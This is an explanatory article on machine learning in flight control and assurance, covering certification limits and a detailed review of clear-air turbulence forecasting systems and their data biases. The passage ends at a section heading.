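# Machine learning in aircraft and spacecraft control: turbulence prediction, its robustness, and the limits of its authority

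## Control, planning and mission decisions, and how flight software is assured

Machine learning in aircraft and spacecraft control is the use of programs whose behaviour comes from data, rather than from rules an engineer wrote, to fly a vehicle or inform the people who fly it. Some programs forecast rough air for pilots and dispatchers, others pick out a runway in a camera image, and in tests a few have moved the controls of a fighter jet or turned a spacecraft. Most flight software is still conventional, meaning that people specified it, wrote it line by line and tested it against the specification. Public accounts tend to call all of this "AI" or "autonomy", so readers can't tell from the label how much a given program may command or what evidence supports its use.

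### Four layers of one flight

Control moves an aircraft towards a target set from outside the control system, such as level wings or a planned route, by repeated measurement and correction. One form is stabilisation. When a gust lifts an airliner's left wing, sensors register the roll and a flight computer moves the ailerons (the hinged surfaces near the wingtips) to level the wings within seconds. Another form is path following, in which the autopilot compares the aircraft's position with the planned route and banks slightly to return to it.

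The line came from route planning. Before departure, a dispatcher used ground software to choose waypoints and cruising levels that would save fuel and avoid storms. Planning can be far harder to compute than control, but it works towards a goal that has already been set, in this case reaching New York.

A mission decision changes the goal of a flight or trades one goal against another. For example, if a passenger collapses halfway across the Atlantic, the captain can continue, turn back or land in the Azores, and has to weigh that passenger's chances against the weather at the island airport, the fuel on board and the other passengers. No instrument shows how far the captain's choice is from the right one, the way an altimeter shows how far the aircraft is from its assigned height.

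Authority, meaning what a system may command without a person's approval and who can override it, is separate from the layer a system works on. An autopilot has considerable authority over control but none over the destination. A turbulence forecast on a pilot's screen has no authority, however accurate it is, because somebody still has to decide whether the aircraft should climb out of the rough air. Software can also work on mission decisions without the power to make them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a demonstration system from the company Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and spot uncertainty. According to the company, "The pilot remains the decision-maker." Authority is harder to settle for an air taxi with no pilot on board. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) points out that the ability to calculate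 a route does not settle whether the vehicle has the authority to choose a new one in mid-air.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications into three levels, from assistance to advanced automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes authority from responsibility. Under it, a program may have some control authority over specific flight functions, but its designer and maintainer remain accountable unless the law assigns accountability to someone else.

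### Loops, models and networks

Aircraft and spacecraft control relies on feedback loops. The system measures a quantity, subtracts it from the target, issues a correction based on the difference, and measures again. In the simplest version, the correction is u = K(r − y), where r is the target, y the measurement and K a fixed number called the gain. If the wings are four degrees off level, the ailerons move in proportion to that error, and as the error falls to three degrees, the command shrinks with it. The aircraft responds sluggishly if the gain is too small, and overshoots and rocks if it is too large. A slightly wrong gain does little harm, because the system keeps measuring and correcting the remaining error.

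A trained model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To build one, engineers collect examples with known answers, such as photographs on which people have marked the runway. A computer repeatedly runs the model on these examples, compares its output with the known answers, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. Engineers usually then freeze the parameters. The FAA calls the result "learned" AI and distinguishes it from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in flight. The agency treats learning AI as a research topic because nobody can qualify every version of it.

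A neural network is a kind of trained model made of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The results become the next layer's inputs. With enough layers and weights, a network can approximate complicated relations between input and output, but a single weight rarely means anything by itself.

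Reinforcement learning does not need known answers. A program tries actions, normally in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts the program to increase the total reward. For a controller, the reward might rise as the aircraft gets closer to its intended path and fall with each violent movement of the controls. People write the reward, and a poorly written reward can train a program to score well while flying badly.

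*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a function from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Collins and the FAA chose it as an early trial of how to approve a neural network under existing rules because it only advises the pilot and does not command the aircraft.

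Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when inputs are noisy, rare, faulty or unlike its training data. A robust flight controller would keep the wings level even if an iced-up probe gave it a false airspeed. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If a cruise-altitude network were trained on flights at middle latitudes and then used over the pole, the unfamiliar cold would be a distribution shift. The operational design domain is the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work and for which its developers have gathered evidence. For the same network, it might be a range of aircraft weights, altitudes and air temperatures.

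A carefully written domain helps with distribution shift only if the training data fill it. A developer may declare every temperature down to −70 °C but have hardly any examples below −60 °C. Between those temperatures the network extrapolates, even though its inputs are within the declared domain. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore list data completeness, meaning coverage of the whole range of valid inputs, among the properties for which the FAA expects evidence.

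### Ordinary assurance

Aviation regulators decide how often they can tolerate a failure based on its consequences. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large airliners, sorts failures into five classes by severity.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
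| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

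The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the last figure, one in a billion flight hours, from a limit of fewer than one accident per ten million hours from all systems together, divided among an assumed hundred potentially fatal failure conditions. The hundred is a round number, but the result fits the FAA's definition of an extremely improbable failure as one not expected during the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. A thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, log 90 million hours. At a rate of one in a billion hours, the chance of a given catastrophic failure occurring at least once in that time is about 9 percent.

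The FAA introduced numerical probabilities in 1982 to supplement engineering judgement, and it still generally considers a small calculated probability of failure insufficient by itself. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and tells designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however reliable it seems. This is why aircraft have duplicated hydraulics, separated wiring, warnings and crew procedures.

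Software is hard to fit into this scheme because it does not wear out. A faulty line of code is faulty from the start, but the fault shows only when some input triggers it, and no one can test every input to a complex system. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is evidence that people systematically looked for mistakes at each step and corrected them, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. The two main industry standards are ARP4754B, which covers the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C, which covers their software. There are five levels of rigour, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software that has no effect on safety.

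Under this method, engineers must trace every requirement to code and a test, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Suppose the aircraft-level requirement is that the autopilot never banks the aircraft beyond 30 degrees. Engineers derive a requirement for the autopilot system from it, then one for the software. They then write a few lines of code that limit the command, and tests that try to push the command past the limit. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. If no test has run a piece of code, either a test is missing or the code should not be there.

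### Where learning breaks the chain

If a trained network replaces those few lines, an engineer can still write down what the network is for and how accurate it must be, but cannot derive the weights from that requirement or explain why a given weight has the value it has. In traditional engineering, each level follows from the one above by reasoning, but with a learned program, in the FAA's words, "those links are broken". The training data replace the detailed requirements, and nobody can review a hundred thousand examples the way a colleague reviews a page of specifications.

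Structural coverage fails in a more misleading way, because the score can still be perfect. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so one test case can yield 100 percent coverage. That score doesn't measure how the network behaves on other inputs. Failure analysis is also harder, because engineers normally list the ways a part can fail and trace how each would affect the aircraft, but the FAA warns that a network's anomalous behaviour may not be identifiable in advance. Developers also train networks on powerful computers and run them on less powerful avionics, where differences in the arithmetic can alter the output.

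A frozen network gives the same output each time it receives the same input. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the European standards group working on the subject, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a frozen network's outputs as neither random nor unpredictable, which is closer to the truth. The problem is that good behaviour on one input is weak evidence about behaviour on a different one, because no human-written rule connects the two.

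Much of the existing assurance method still applies to machine learning. The severity classes do not change, and the ordinary code that performs the network's multiplications can go through ordinary checks. But there is no agreed way to connect the requirements to the network's weights. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) was written to assess the existing standards against machine learning and to outline what a new one would need. That new standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 according to EUROCAE. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect its first edition to cover only the less critical levels, C and D, which would include the cruise-altitude adviser, a level D function.

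### Why testing alone cannot close the gap

If nobody can trace a network's behaviour to requirements, one might simply fly it for long enough and count the failures. The arithmetic is against this. Suppose failures arrive at a constant average rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the tester needs a T so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would get through without a failure only 5% of the time:

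e^(−T/10⁹) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) × 10⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours.

One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to accumulate three billion flight hours. A thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years, with no failures and no changes to the software.

The argument comes from Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers who wrote about conventionally programmed software in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a slightly different case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. A single failure would take about ten billion hours of testing on average, or 1,141,550 years with one unit on test and 114 years with ten thousand.

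They also ruled out a popular alternative, which is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take around 340,000 years. (The match with the figure above is a coincidence.) Retraining a network is worse still, because it can change every weight at once, and the old version's clean record does not automatically carry over to the new one.

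Simulation is a more practical way to accumulate test hours now than it was in 1993. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would get through three billion simulated hours in about four months. But the result would apply to the real world only if someone showed that the simulator leaves out nothing that causes a failure once in a billion hours, and there is least data on such rare events. Butler and Finelli add that every test needs a way to check the program's answer, which can take longer than running the program.

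Testing is still useful at lower levels. The same formula gives 300,000 hours for a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, the threshold for major failures, and the thousand-airliner fleet would fly that in about five weeks. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that following a standard without trying to quantify it may miss chances to reduce risk, though he does not expect this to be practical everywhere. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that science can justify "relatively modest". The two positions are compatible, and together they suggest why advisory functions are a sensible place to start, because a feasible amount of testing can provide substantial evidence of reliability where a failure is minor.

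For catastrophic failures, assurance must also come from other sources, which could be design, formal verification or backups. Designers can restrict what the learned component may command so that its worst output is survivable. Formal verification can prove that a network meets a stated property for every input in a stated range, but not that the property was the right one to require. A backup can take over when the learned component behaves incorrectly. In runtime assurance, for example, an independent monitor corrects or replaces a complex controller's commands.

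Backups deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written programs that run once a second and vote on the answer, each failing once in a million runs. They calculate that the system would fail about once per hundred million hours if the programs failed independently. Without that assumption, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. The assumption has held up poorly in experiments. In the best-known one, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separate teams evidently make mistakes on the same hard cases. Two networks trained on the same data have even more in common, including any gaps in that data, so a second network is a doubtful backup for the first. A short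 conventional program that engineers can check line by line is a better candidate, at least where the safe action is simple to specify.

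## Forecasting clear-air turbulence with machine learning

In May 2024, a Boeing 777 flying from London to Singapore hit severe turbulence over Myanmar. One passenger died and 144 passengers and crew were injured, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' international trade association. Crews use turbulence forecasts only as advice, and developers can check the forecasts against the conditions that thousands of flights encountered.

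Clear-air turbulence is the hardest kind for crews to spot. It occurs outside storm clouds, usually near jet streams or mountains, and weather radar misses it because radar relies on reflections from droplets or ice. Some systems sense gusts just ahead of the nose, but to avoid a rough region altogether, a crew needs a forecast or a report from another aircraft.

### Why clear air turns rough

At cruising altitude, air usually resists vertical motion. A parcel of air pushed upwards is denser than the air around it, so it sinks back, overshoots and rises again. The angular frequency of this oscillation is the buoyancy frequency, N. At N = 0.01 per second, one full cycle takes about ten and a half minutes (2π/0.01 = 628 seconds). A larger N means the air is more strongly layered, so an eddy needs more energy to overturn it.

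That energy comes from wind shear, here the change of wind with height. Shear is strong around jet streams, the narrow bands of fast wind high in the atmosphere. Where a fast layer of air slides over a slower one, ripples form between them. The crests travel faster than the troughs, and with enough shear they break like surf. *Clear Air Turbulence and Aviation Operations* (2025), a literature review, gives this process, called Kelvin–Helmholtz instability, as the main cause of clear-air turbulence.

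The Richardson number compares the two effects:

Ri = N²/S²

where S is the shear. Instability becomes possible when Ri falls below 0.25, and a short energy argument shows where that number comes from. Take two parcels of equal mass, one a small height h above the other, and swap them. Raising the heavier air and lowering the lighter air costs N²h² for each kilogram in a parcel. The parcels' speeds differ by Sh, and if mixing brings both to the average speed, it releases ¼S²h². The shear can therefore pay for the swap only if ¼S² is greater than N², which is the same as Ri < 0.25.

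Suppose N is 0.01 per second and the wind strengthens by 25 metres per second over one kilometre of height. The shear is then 25/1,000 = 0.025 per second, and Ri = 0.0001/0.000625 = 0.16, so waves can grow and break. With the same N, a shear of 20 metres per second per kilometre gives an Ri of exactly 0.25, and 15 gives a stable 0.44. A low Ri makes turbulence possible but not certain, and according to the review, low values also occur in smooth air.

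### Measuring turbulence, and why weather models miss it

Pilots have long reported turbulence by radio as light, moderate or severe. Their ratings depend on the aircraft as well as the air, because a gust that throws a small jet about may barely disturb a large one. The reports also come late because, as the Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) points out, crews send them only after dealing with the rough air.

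The eddy dissipation rate (EDR) describes turbulence in the air itself. Large eddies break into smaller and smaller ones until viscosity turns their motion into heat. The rate ε is the energy lost this way per kilogram of air per second, and meteorologists use its cube root, EDR = ε^(1/3), in m^(2/3)/s. Because of the cube root, air with an EDR of 0.2 dissipates energy eight times as fast as air with an EDR of 0.1.

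Airliners can calculate EDR with conventional software and no new sensors. *A Generalized Richardson Number Diagnostic for Turbulence in the Free Atmosphere* (Foudad, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The onboard program samples the vertical wind eight times a second, splits ten-second stretches of the data into their component frequencies, and calculates an EDR every minute. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds, so each stretch spans eddies of about the size that shakes the aircraft.

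EDR values are more standardized than the severity labels attached to them. Foudad and colleagues classify turbulence as moderate from 0.20 and severe from 0.30. In *The Graphical Turbulence Guidance Nowcast (GTGN) Product*, Deierling, Pearson and colleagues (2022) use thresholds of 0.22 and 0.34, which they derived by matching EDR with pilot reports. They also list an older international scale with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5. An EDR of 0.32 is therefore severe by Foudad and colleagues' thresholds but moderate by the other two sets.

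Aircraft respond to eddies from about 100 metres to 3 kilometres across, according to Deierling and colleagues. A weather model needs several grid points to represent one eddy, but the points are about 31 kilometres apart in ERA5, the European reconstruction of past weather that many turbulence studies use, and 3 kilometres apart in the best routine US model. Foudad and colleagues do not expect direct forecasts at the necessary scale in the foreseeable future.

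Forecasters therefore calculate diagnostics, which are formulas that use the large-scale wind and temperature to estimate how likely small eddies are. One is the Richardson number (Ri), and another is the Ellrod index, which multiplies vertical shear by deformation, the stretching and twisting of the horizontal wind. Coarse grids change what these numbers mean. On ERA5, Foudad and colleagues best separated rough from smooth air by warning whenever Ri was below 2.165, almost nine times the theoretical limit. At N = 0.01 per second, that threshold corresponds to a shear of just under 7 metres per second per kilometre. The likely reason is that the grid averages over thin sheets of much stronger shear, so a moderately low average Ri can indicate that such sheets are present.

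### The US forecast and its Nowcast

The main public system in the United States is Graphical Turbulence Guidance (GTG), which the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) developed with funding from the FAA. Version 4 went into service on 30 March 2026, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 25-80 Updated* (2026). GTG uses winds and temperatures from the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh, a conventional weather model with a 3-kilometre grid, to calculate diagnostics for clear-air turbulence, mountain waves and storms. It calibrates them separately for the lowest layer of the atmosphere, for the troposphere above that layer, and for the stratosphere.

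Diagnostics such as the Richardson number and the Ellrod index are in different units, so GTG converts each one to EDR using statistics of past turbulence. It then averages the results, with weights chosen to best match observations. The review reports that this average outperforms any single diagnostic. GTG issues a new forecast every hour for the next 18 hours, which suits a dispatcher choosing a route before departure.

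The Graphical Turbulence Guidance Nowcast (GTGN) is for crews already in the air. The upgraded version debuted on 30 July 2026, according to the National Weather Service's launch notice (2026). In September, *Prepare for takeoff into smoother skies* (Merket, 2026) described it as fully operational. It covers only the continental United States, though NCAR is working on a global version.

Every 15 minutes, GTGN adjusts the latest one- or two-hour GTG forecast to fit recent observations. The National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-08* (2026) lists these observations as pilot reports, automatic EDR reports from aircraft, radar, lightning and airport weather observations. GTGN puts the turbulence estimates on the EDR scale so that it can blend them. For example, if the forecast is 0.10 at 37,000 feet over Tennessee and an airliner there has just measured 0.25, GTGN raises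 the values around that point. Reports of smooth air also keep it from spreading a warning too widely.

The radar part measures how much the speeds of droplets vary within the beam and converts that spread to EDR. It does not rely on the strength of the echo, which Deierling and colleagues call an unreliable guide to turbulence. This method works inside clouds, while lightning data help with storms and airport reports help near the ground. In clear air at cruising height, the corrections have to come mainly from aircraft, so one usually has to fly through the turbulence before the forecast can be corrected.

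The result is a three-dimensional grid of EDR with points 3 kilometres apart horizontally, at 51 altitudes: 100 feet above the ground, then every 1,000 feet up to 50,000. The earlier version had a 13-kilometre grid, too coarse to pick out a single mountain or storm cell. The vertical detail matters because turbulent regions are shallow. According to the review, a turbulent region near a jet stream is typically 100 to 300 miles long, 50 to 100 miles wide and only 5,000 feet deep, so crews usually look for smoother air by climbing or descending.

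Before its launch, GTGN passed an FAA safety panel's review, and Merket reports that pilots who tried it in the cockpit responded positively. The panel reviewed it as a weather product, which is a different process from the line-by-line assurance that DO-178C requires of onboard software. Deierling and colleagues describe a February 2021 case in which an earlier version correctly placed narrow bands of moderate turbulence over Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee, and the smooth air beside them. Because the developers chose this case, it is useful mainly as an illustration of the method and is weaker evidence of its reliability.

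Very little of this is machine learning. The weather model solves equations of motion, and the diagnostics are formulas from fluid dynamics. Only the conversion to EDR and the weights in the average are learned from data, and only in the sense that the slope of a fitted line is. The National Weather Service's notices on GTG and GTGN mention no neural network or other trained model. Based on those notices, news reports that call GTGN an AI forecast would be wrong.

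NCAR has experimented with learned versions for years. *Using Random Forests to Diagnose Aviation Turbulence* (Williams, 2014) fed radar, satellite, lightning and weather-model data into a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the shear is above a certain value. Williams expected the Aviation Weather Center to put the algorithm into operation in 2014.

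### Learned models

A learned turbulence model usually keeps the physical diagnostics but replaces their weighted average with a function fitted to past turbulence data. The function can represent combinations of diagnostics that a weighted sum cannot, such as strong shear that matters only when the layering is weak.

In *Aviation Turbulence Forecasting at Upper Levels with Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), Muñoz-Esparza, Sharman and Deierling built such a model to predict EDR itself. Its inputs were variables and diagnostics from six-hour forecasts by the same 3-kilometre weather model that GTGN now uses, for altitudes from 20,000 to 45,000 feet. They trained it to match EDR values that aircraft had measured automatically. They tried random forests and gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time and fits each to the remaining errors.

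Predicting EDR lets an airline choose its own warning threshold for each aircraft, whereas a yes-or-no model has a threshold already built in. *Enhancing Clear-Air Turbulence Forecasts* (2025) also predicts EDR, over North America, with a neural network that accounts for how conditions develop over time. Its data set combines ERA5 with pilot reports, and it uses measured EDR to correct the final forecast.

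In *Predictive Modeling of High-Altitude Clear Air Turbulence in the United States* (July 2026), Gökdeniz and Ülkü instead modelled pilots' reports of turbulence. They collected 19,213 reports of light to severe clear-air turbulence over the United States from 2022 to 2024, at five pressure levels between roughly 27,000 and 39,000 feet. They added the same number of reports of no turbulence, for a total of 38,426 cases.

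For each report, they looked up the ERA5 weather at that place and hour and calculated diagnostics, including the Richardson number and several variants of the Ellrod index. They also looked up the reported aircraft type in a performance database from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, to get quantities such as drag and wing loading (the weight per square metre of wing). Including these quantities is sensible because a heavily loaded wing responds less to a given gust.

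They randomly assigned 70 percent of the cases to training and 30 percent to testing, then compared five methods. XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, performed best, with an AUC of 0.904.

AUC is the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms as the warning threshold changes. An AUC of 0.904 means that the model has a 90.4 percent chance of scoring a randomly chosen turbulent report higher than a randomly chosen smooth one, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It does not mean that 90.4 percent of forecasts were right. At the threshold the study used, XGBoost detected 81 percent of the turbulent reports, and 16 percent of its warnings were false, in a test where half the cases were turbulent by design. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather, so the study tested how well the model identifies turbulence when the weather is already known. A real forecast would add the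 weather model's own errors.

The aircraft data contributed very little. The AUC was 0.901 without them. Gökdeniz and Ülkü emphasize moderate-to-severe turbulence, where the share of cases detected rose from 84.5 to 86.6 percent with the aircraft data, a gain they consider statistically significant. Their case is weak because the gain is only about one and a half times the variation between different splits of the data, false warnings rose from 13.9 to 15.0 percent, and the AUC for that category stayed at 0.928.

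Location mattered more than any diagnostic. Longitude accounted for 11 percent of XGBoost's feature importance, a measure of how much the trees rely on each input, and 17.5 percent in LightGBM, a similar method. The best diagnostic, an Ellrod variant, accounted for about 8 percent in both. Gökdeniz and Ülkü attribute longitude's importance to mountains and regional weather, but air traffic also varies by location, and pilots can report turbulence only where they fly.

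Rosette, França and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clear-Air Turbulence Detection with Hybrid Predictive Models*, worked on a much smaller scale. They studied the region covering São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and Belo Horizonte, which is Brazil's busiest airspace and has no operational clear-air turbulence forecast designed for it. Their method is hybrid in that a conventional global weather model supplies the inputs and a learned model classifies them. Unlike the ERA5 study, this one used forecast data.

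The researchers used vertical acceleration recorded by LATAM's Airbus A320s from 2018 to 2021 as evidence of turbulence. They counted an event as severe if the acceleration reached 1.8 g or fell to 0.2 g. Only 85 of the 8,550 events at cruise level qualified, and the researchers matched these with 85 randomly chosen cases without recorded turbulence.

Rosette and colleagues had 170 cases and 67,500 possible predictors, one for each of 12 variables at every point of a grid 25 points long, 25 wide and 9 levels deep. With so many predictors and so few cases, some will match the turbulence by chance. They tested each predictor for a difference between severe and smooth cases, controlled for the number of tests, and kept the 13 strongest. Nearly all were Ellrod indices or the Brown index, another shear-based diagnostic, at particular points between about 30,000 and 34,000 feet. They repeated the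 selection within each training set so that test cases would not influence it.

A neural network with a single hidden layer of ten neurons did best, with an AUC of 0.95 ± 0.03. A random forest got 0.94, and logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum, got 0.93. These differences are well within the error, so the result is better evidence for the value of the 13 predictors than for that of the network. With all 13 as inputs, the network has 151 adjustable parameters, more than the 136 cases in each training set.

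Logistic regression did far worse in the US study, at 0.767 without aircraft data. One probable reason is that severe turbulence is easier to tell from none than light turbulence is. Another is that Rosette and colleagues selected predictors whose averages differed between the two groups, which is the kind of difference a weighted sum can use.

A physical formula provides a useful baseline. Foudad and colleagues extended the Richardson number to include horizontal changes in the wind:

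Ri = N²/[S² + 5,000 × (D² + F²)]

Here D is horizontal divergence, the spreading of the wind, and F is deformation. Their squares are tens of thousands of times smaller than S², but horizontal mixing is far stronger than vertical mixing. The factor of 5,000, the only tuned number in the formula, accounts for that. In a test on more than 247 million automatic EDR reports, the formula had an AUC of 0.855 for moderate or worse turbulence, against 0.823 for the ordinary Richardson number and 0.834 for the Ellrod index.

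| Model | Weather data | Evidence of turbulence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foudad and colleagues, physical formula | ERA5, 2017–2024 | Measured EDR, moderate or worse | 0.855 |
| Muñoz-Esparza and colleagues, decision trees | Six-hour forecasts, 2018–2019 | Measured EDR | 0.770–0.906, as listed by Gökdeniz and Ülkü |
| Gökdeniz and Ülkü, XGBoost | ERA5, 2022–2024 | Pilot reports, light to severe | 0.904 |
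| Rosette and colleagues, small neural network | Global forecasts, 2018–2021 | A320 acceleration, severe only | 0.95 |

The scores in the last column can't be used to rank the four methods, because each comes from different flights and a different definition of turbulence. Learning scores higher than physics, and Brazil scores highest, but only a test of all four on the same flights could show how much the learned part adds.

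### What reaches the cockpit

IATA's largest turbulence service for airlines, Turbulence Aware, shares measurements but does not forecast turbulence. Software on a participating aircraft calculates EDR and sends it to the airline's server by data link. The server passes it to IATA's database, which checks the reports, removes the airline's identity and distributes them to other carriers. Each report gives the time, position, altitude, average and peak EDR, wind and temperature. According to IATA, 31 airlines with more than 3,300 aircraft were taking part as of April 2026, and participants sent 64 million reports in 2025, up from 19 million in 2019.

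Lufthansa pilots see the reports as coloured symbols on the navigation map, according to Frequent Business Traveler's *Lufthansa Joins IATA Turbulence Aware Program* (2026). A symbol ahead at the same altitude gives the crew time to suspend the meal service, switch on the seat-belt sign or ask for another route. In *Navigating Turbulent Skies with Certainty*, Fox (2025), writing as IATA's director of flight operations, cautions that the service is "not a fail-safe". A stretch of map without symbols may mean smooth air, or that no participating aircraft has been there recently. Fox said IATA was still working with airlines on using AI to turn the data into predictions.

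SkyPath already sells a machine-learning forecast to fill such gaps. Its model combines turbulence observations with weather-model output, terrain and climate data to predict turbulence up to 12 hours ahead. In Aircraft IT's *Closing the Gap* (2026), a text promoting the product, the company says that it collects 9 billion turbulence samples a year and that its forecasts are "over 90%" accurate. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a definition, since a program that always predicted smooth air would be right for more than 99 percent of the reports Foudad and colleagues used.

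All Nippon Airways adopted a deep-learning turbulence forecast from the Tokyo company BlueWX in August 2025, after trials with 2,500 pilots. The airline says the forecast is 86 percent accurate, according to FlightGlobal. Miyamoto's research summary, *深層学習を用いた乱気流・風の予測モデルの開発* ("Development of turbulence and wind prediction models using deep learning"), gives a figure of 0.76 for an earlier high-altitude model over North America and says accuracy was not yet high at low altitudes or in regions with few samples. The two figures may describe different versions and tests, so they don't necessarily conflict, but the summary gives more detail about where the model is less accurate.

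Computers on the ground produce most of these forecasts, which crews and dispatchers receive as information. The main calculation on the aircraft is EDR, which conventional software computes for air the aircraft has already passed through. Pilots can open the GTGN map on a mobile version of the Aviation Weather Center's website, and Delta has tried it in a tablet app. Neither the map nor the app is connected to the autopilot. If the map shows smoother air 4,000 feet higher, the captain has to decide whether the aircraft is light enough to climb and whether the extra fuel is worth it, and then ask air traffic control for permission.

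## How turbulence forecasts go wrong

When a captain climbs to avoid forecast turbulence, the aircraft never measures the air it avoided. Even if that air was rough, a later check may count the forecast as a false alarm. In *An Integrated Approach to Mid- and Upper-Level Turbulence Forecasting*, Sharman, Tebaldi and colleagues (2006) saw a possible sign of this in data from about 85 United Airlines Boeing 757s. The turbulence the aircraft measured differed from what a weather model implied, possibly because crews had succeeded in avoiding rough air. Developers train and test forecasts on measurements from the air that aircraft flew through, so the missing measurements affect both.

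### Pilots' reports as labels

Many models use pilots' reports of how rough the air was as training labels. *A Comparative Study of Pilot Reports and In Situ EDR Measurements* (2025) checked such reports against automatic measurements from 606 China Eastern Airlines aircraft. For 242 events in 2021, the same aircraft supplied both a report and a measurement.

Pilot reports had a median delay of two minutes and a median position error of 25 kilometres. The delay was longer in severe turbulence. Position errors arise partly because pilots give their position relative to a radio beacon, and if a pilot reports being "near" one, the record gives the beacon's own coordinates. On ERA5's 31-kilometre grid, an error of 25 kilometres usually puts the report in the right cell or the next one. On a 3-kilometre grid, the same error is about eight cells, so a finer weather model helps little when the reports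 used as labels are this imprecise.

Severity is just as uncertain. Pilots called 46 of the events severe, but fewer than 28 percent of those exceeded an EDR of 0.45, the current international threshold for medium-sized aircraft. The study attributes this to overestimation by pilots, but acknowledges that the threshold may be too high for practical use. Most of the 46 measured between 0.25 and 0.45, and many of them would count as severe under Foudad and colleagues' threshold of 0.30. Measured EDR is also biased, though less so, since wide-body aircraft recorded lower values than narrow-bodies.

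Pilot reports mostly leave out smooth air. Only 2.6 percent of the Chinese pilot reports were of light turbulence and almost none were of smooth air, whereas 93.5 percent of the automatic records were smooth or light. Pilot reports are also scarce at night. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wanted more reports from cargo airlines, which fly a lot at night. The NTSB has also recommended collecting smooth-air reports systematically and taking the time and position of reports from air traffic control displays. Automatic EDR solves most of these problems, but the equipment is too expensive for some airlines.

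### Weather or reporting habits

Longitude was the most important input in the US study by Gökdeniz and Ülkü, with a share of up to 17.5 percent. The models may have learned either where turbulence occurs or where pilots report it.

Heavy traffic can't explain the result by itself, because pilots also reported the smooth cases, and a busy region produces more reports of both rough and smooth air. Longitude helps only if the ratio of rough to smooth reports varies from place to place. Mountains could cause that variation, or a group of controllers could cause it by routinely asking crews about the ride and so collecting more reports of smooth air.

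Some patterns in the study may reflect pilots' reporting habits. Reports of rough air mostly came from places where a variant of the Ellrod index was high, but New York, with its crowded airspace, was an exception. Gökdeniz and Ülkü also found the fewest reports between 06:00 and 11:00 and suggested extra caution on winter evenings. If those hours are in Universal Time, as aviation reports usually are, they fall in the middle of the American night, when few pilots report anything. In China, the daily cycle of turbulence records closely followed the number of flights. Pilot reports there clustered around airports and beacons, and largely missed the severe turbulence that automatic measurements showed near the south-eastern edge of the Tibetan Plateau.

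Two tests would help settle the question. Researchers could train the model on pilot reports from 2022 and 2023, with and without coordinates, and test both versions against automatic EDR measurements from 2024. If coordinates improved predictions of measured turbulence, they would contain real information about terrain or climate, but if they improved only predictions of pilot reports, the model would have learned reporting habits. Researchers could also leave the western third of the country out of the training data and test the model there. A sharp fall in its score would mean that it depended on local patterns.

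Results from the study's random 70/30 split can't settle either question. Two pilots may report the same rough patch an hour apart, and if one report is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model is tested on a patch it was trained on, which inflates its score.

Researchers can also correct the data. *Climatologies of Upper-Level Turbulence over the Continental U.S. and Oceans* (Sharman, Wolff and colleagues, 2002) develops a way to remove the effect of traffic patterns from nearly two million pilot reports. *How representative are turbulence diagnostic statistics on seasonal time scales?* (Kaluza, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses only regularly sampled flight tracks from an archive of several hundred million EDR reports. Neither method recovers data on the turbulence that crews avoided.

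### Rare events and misleading scores

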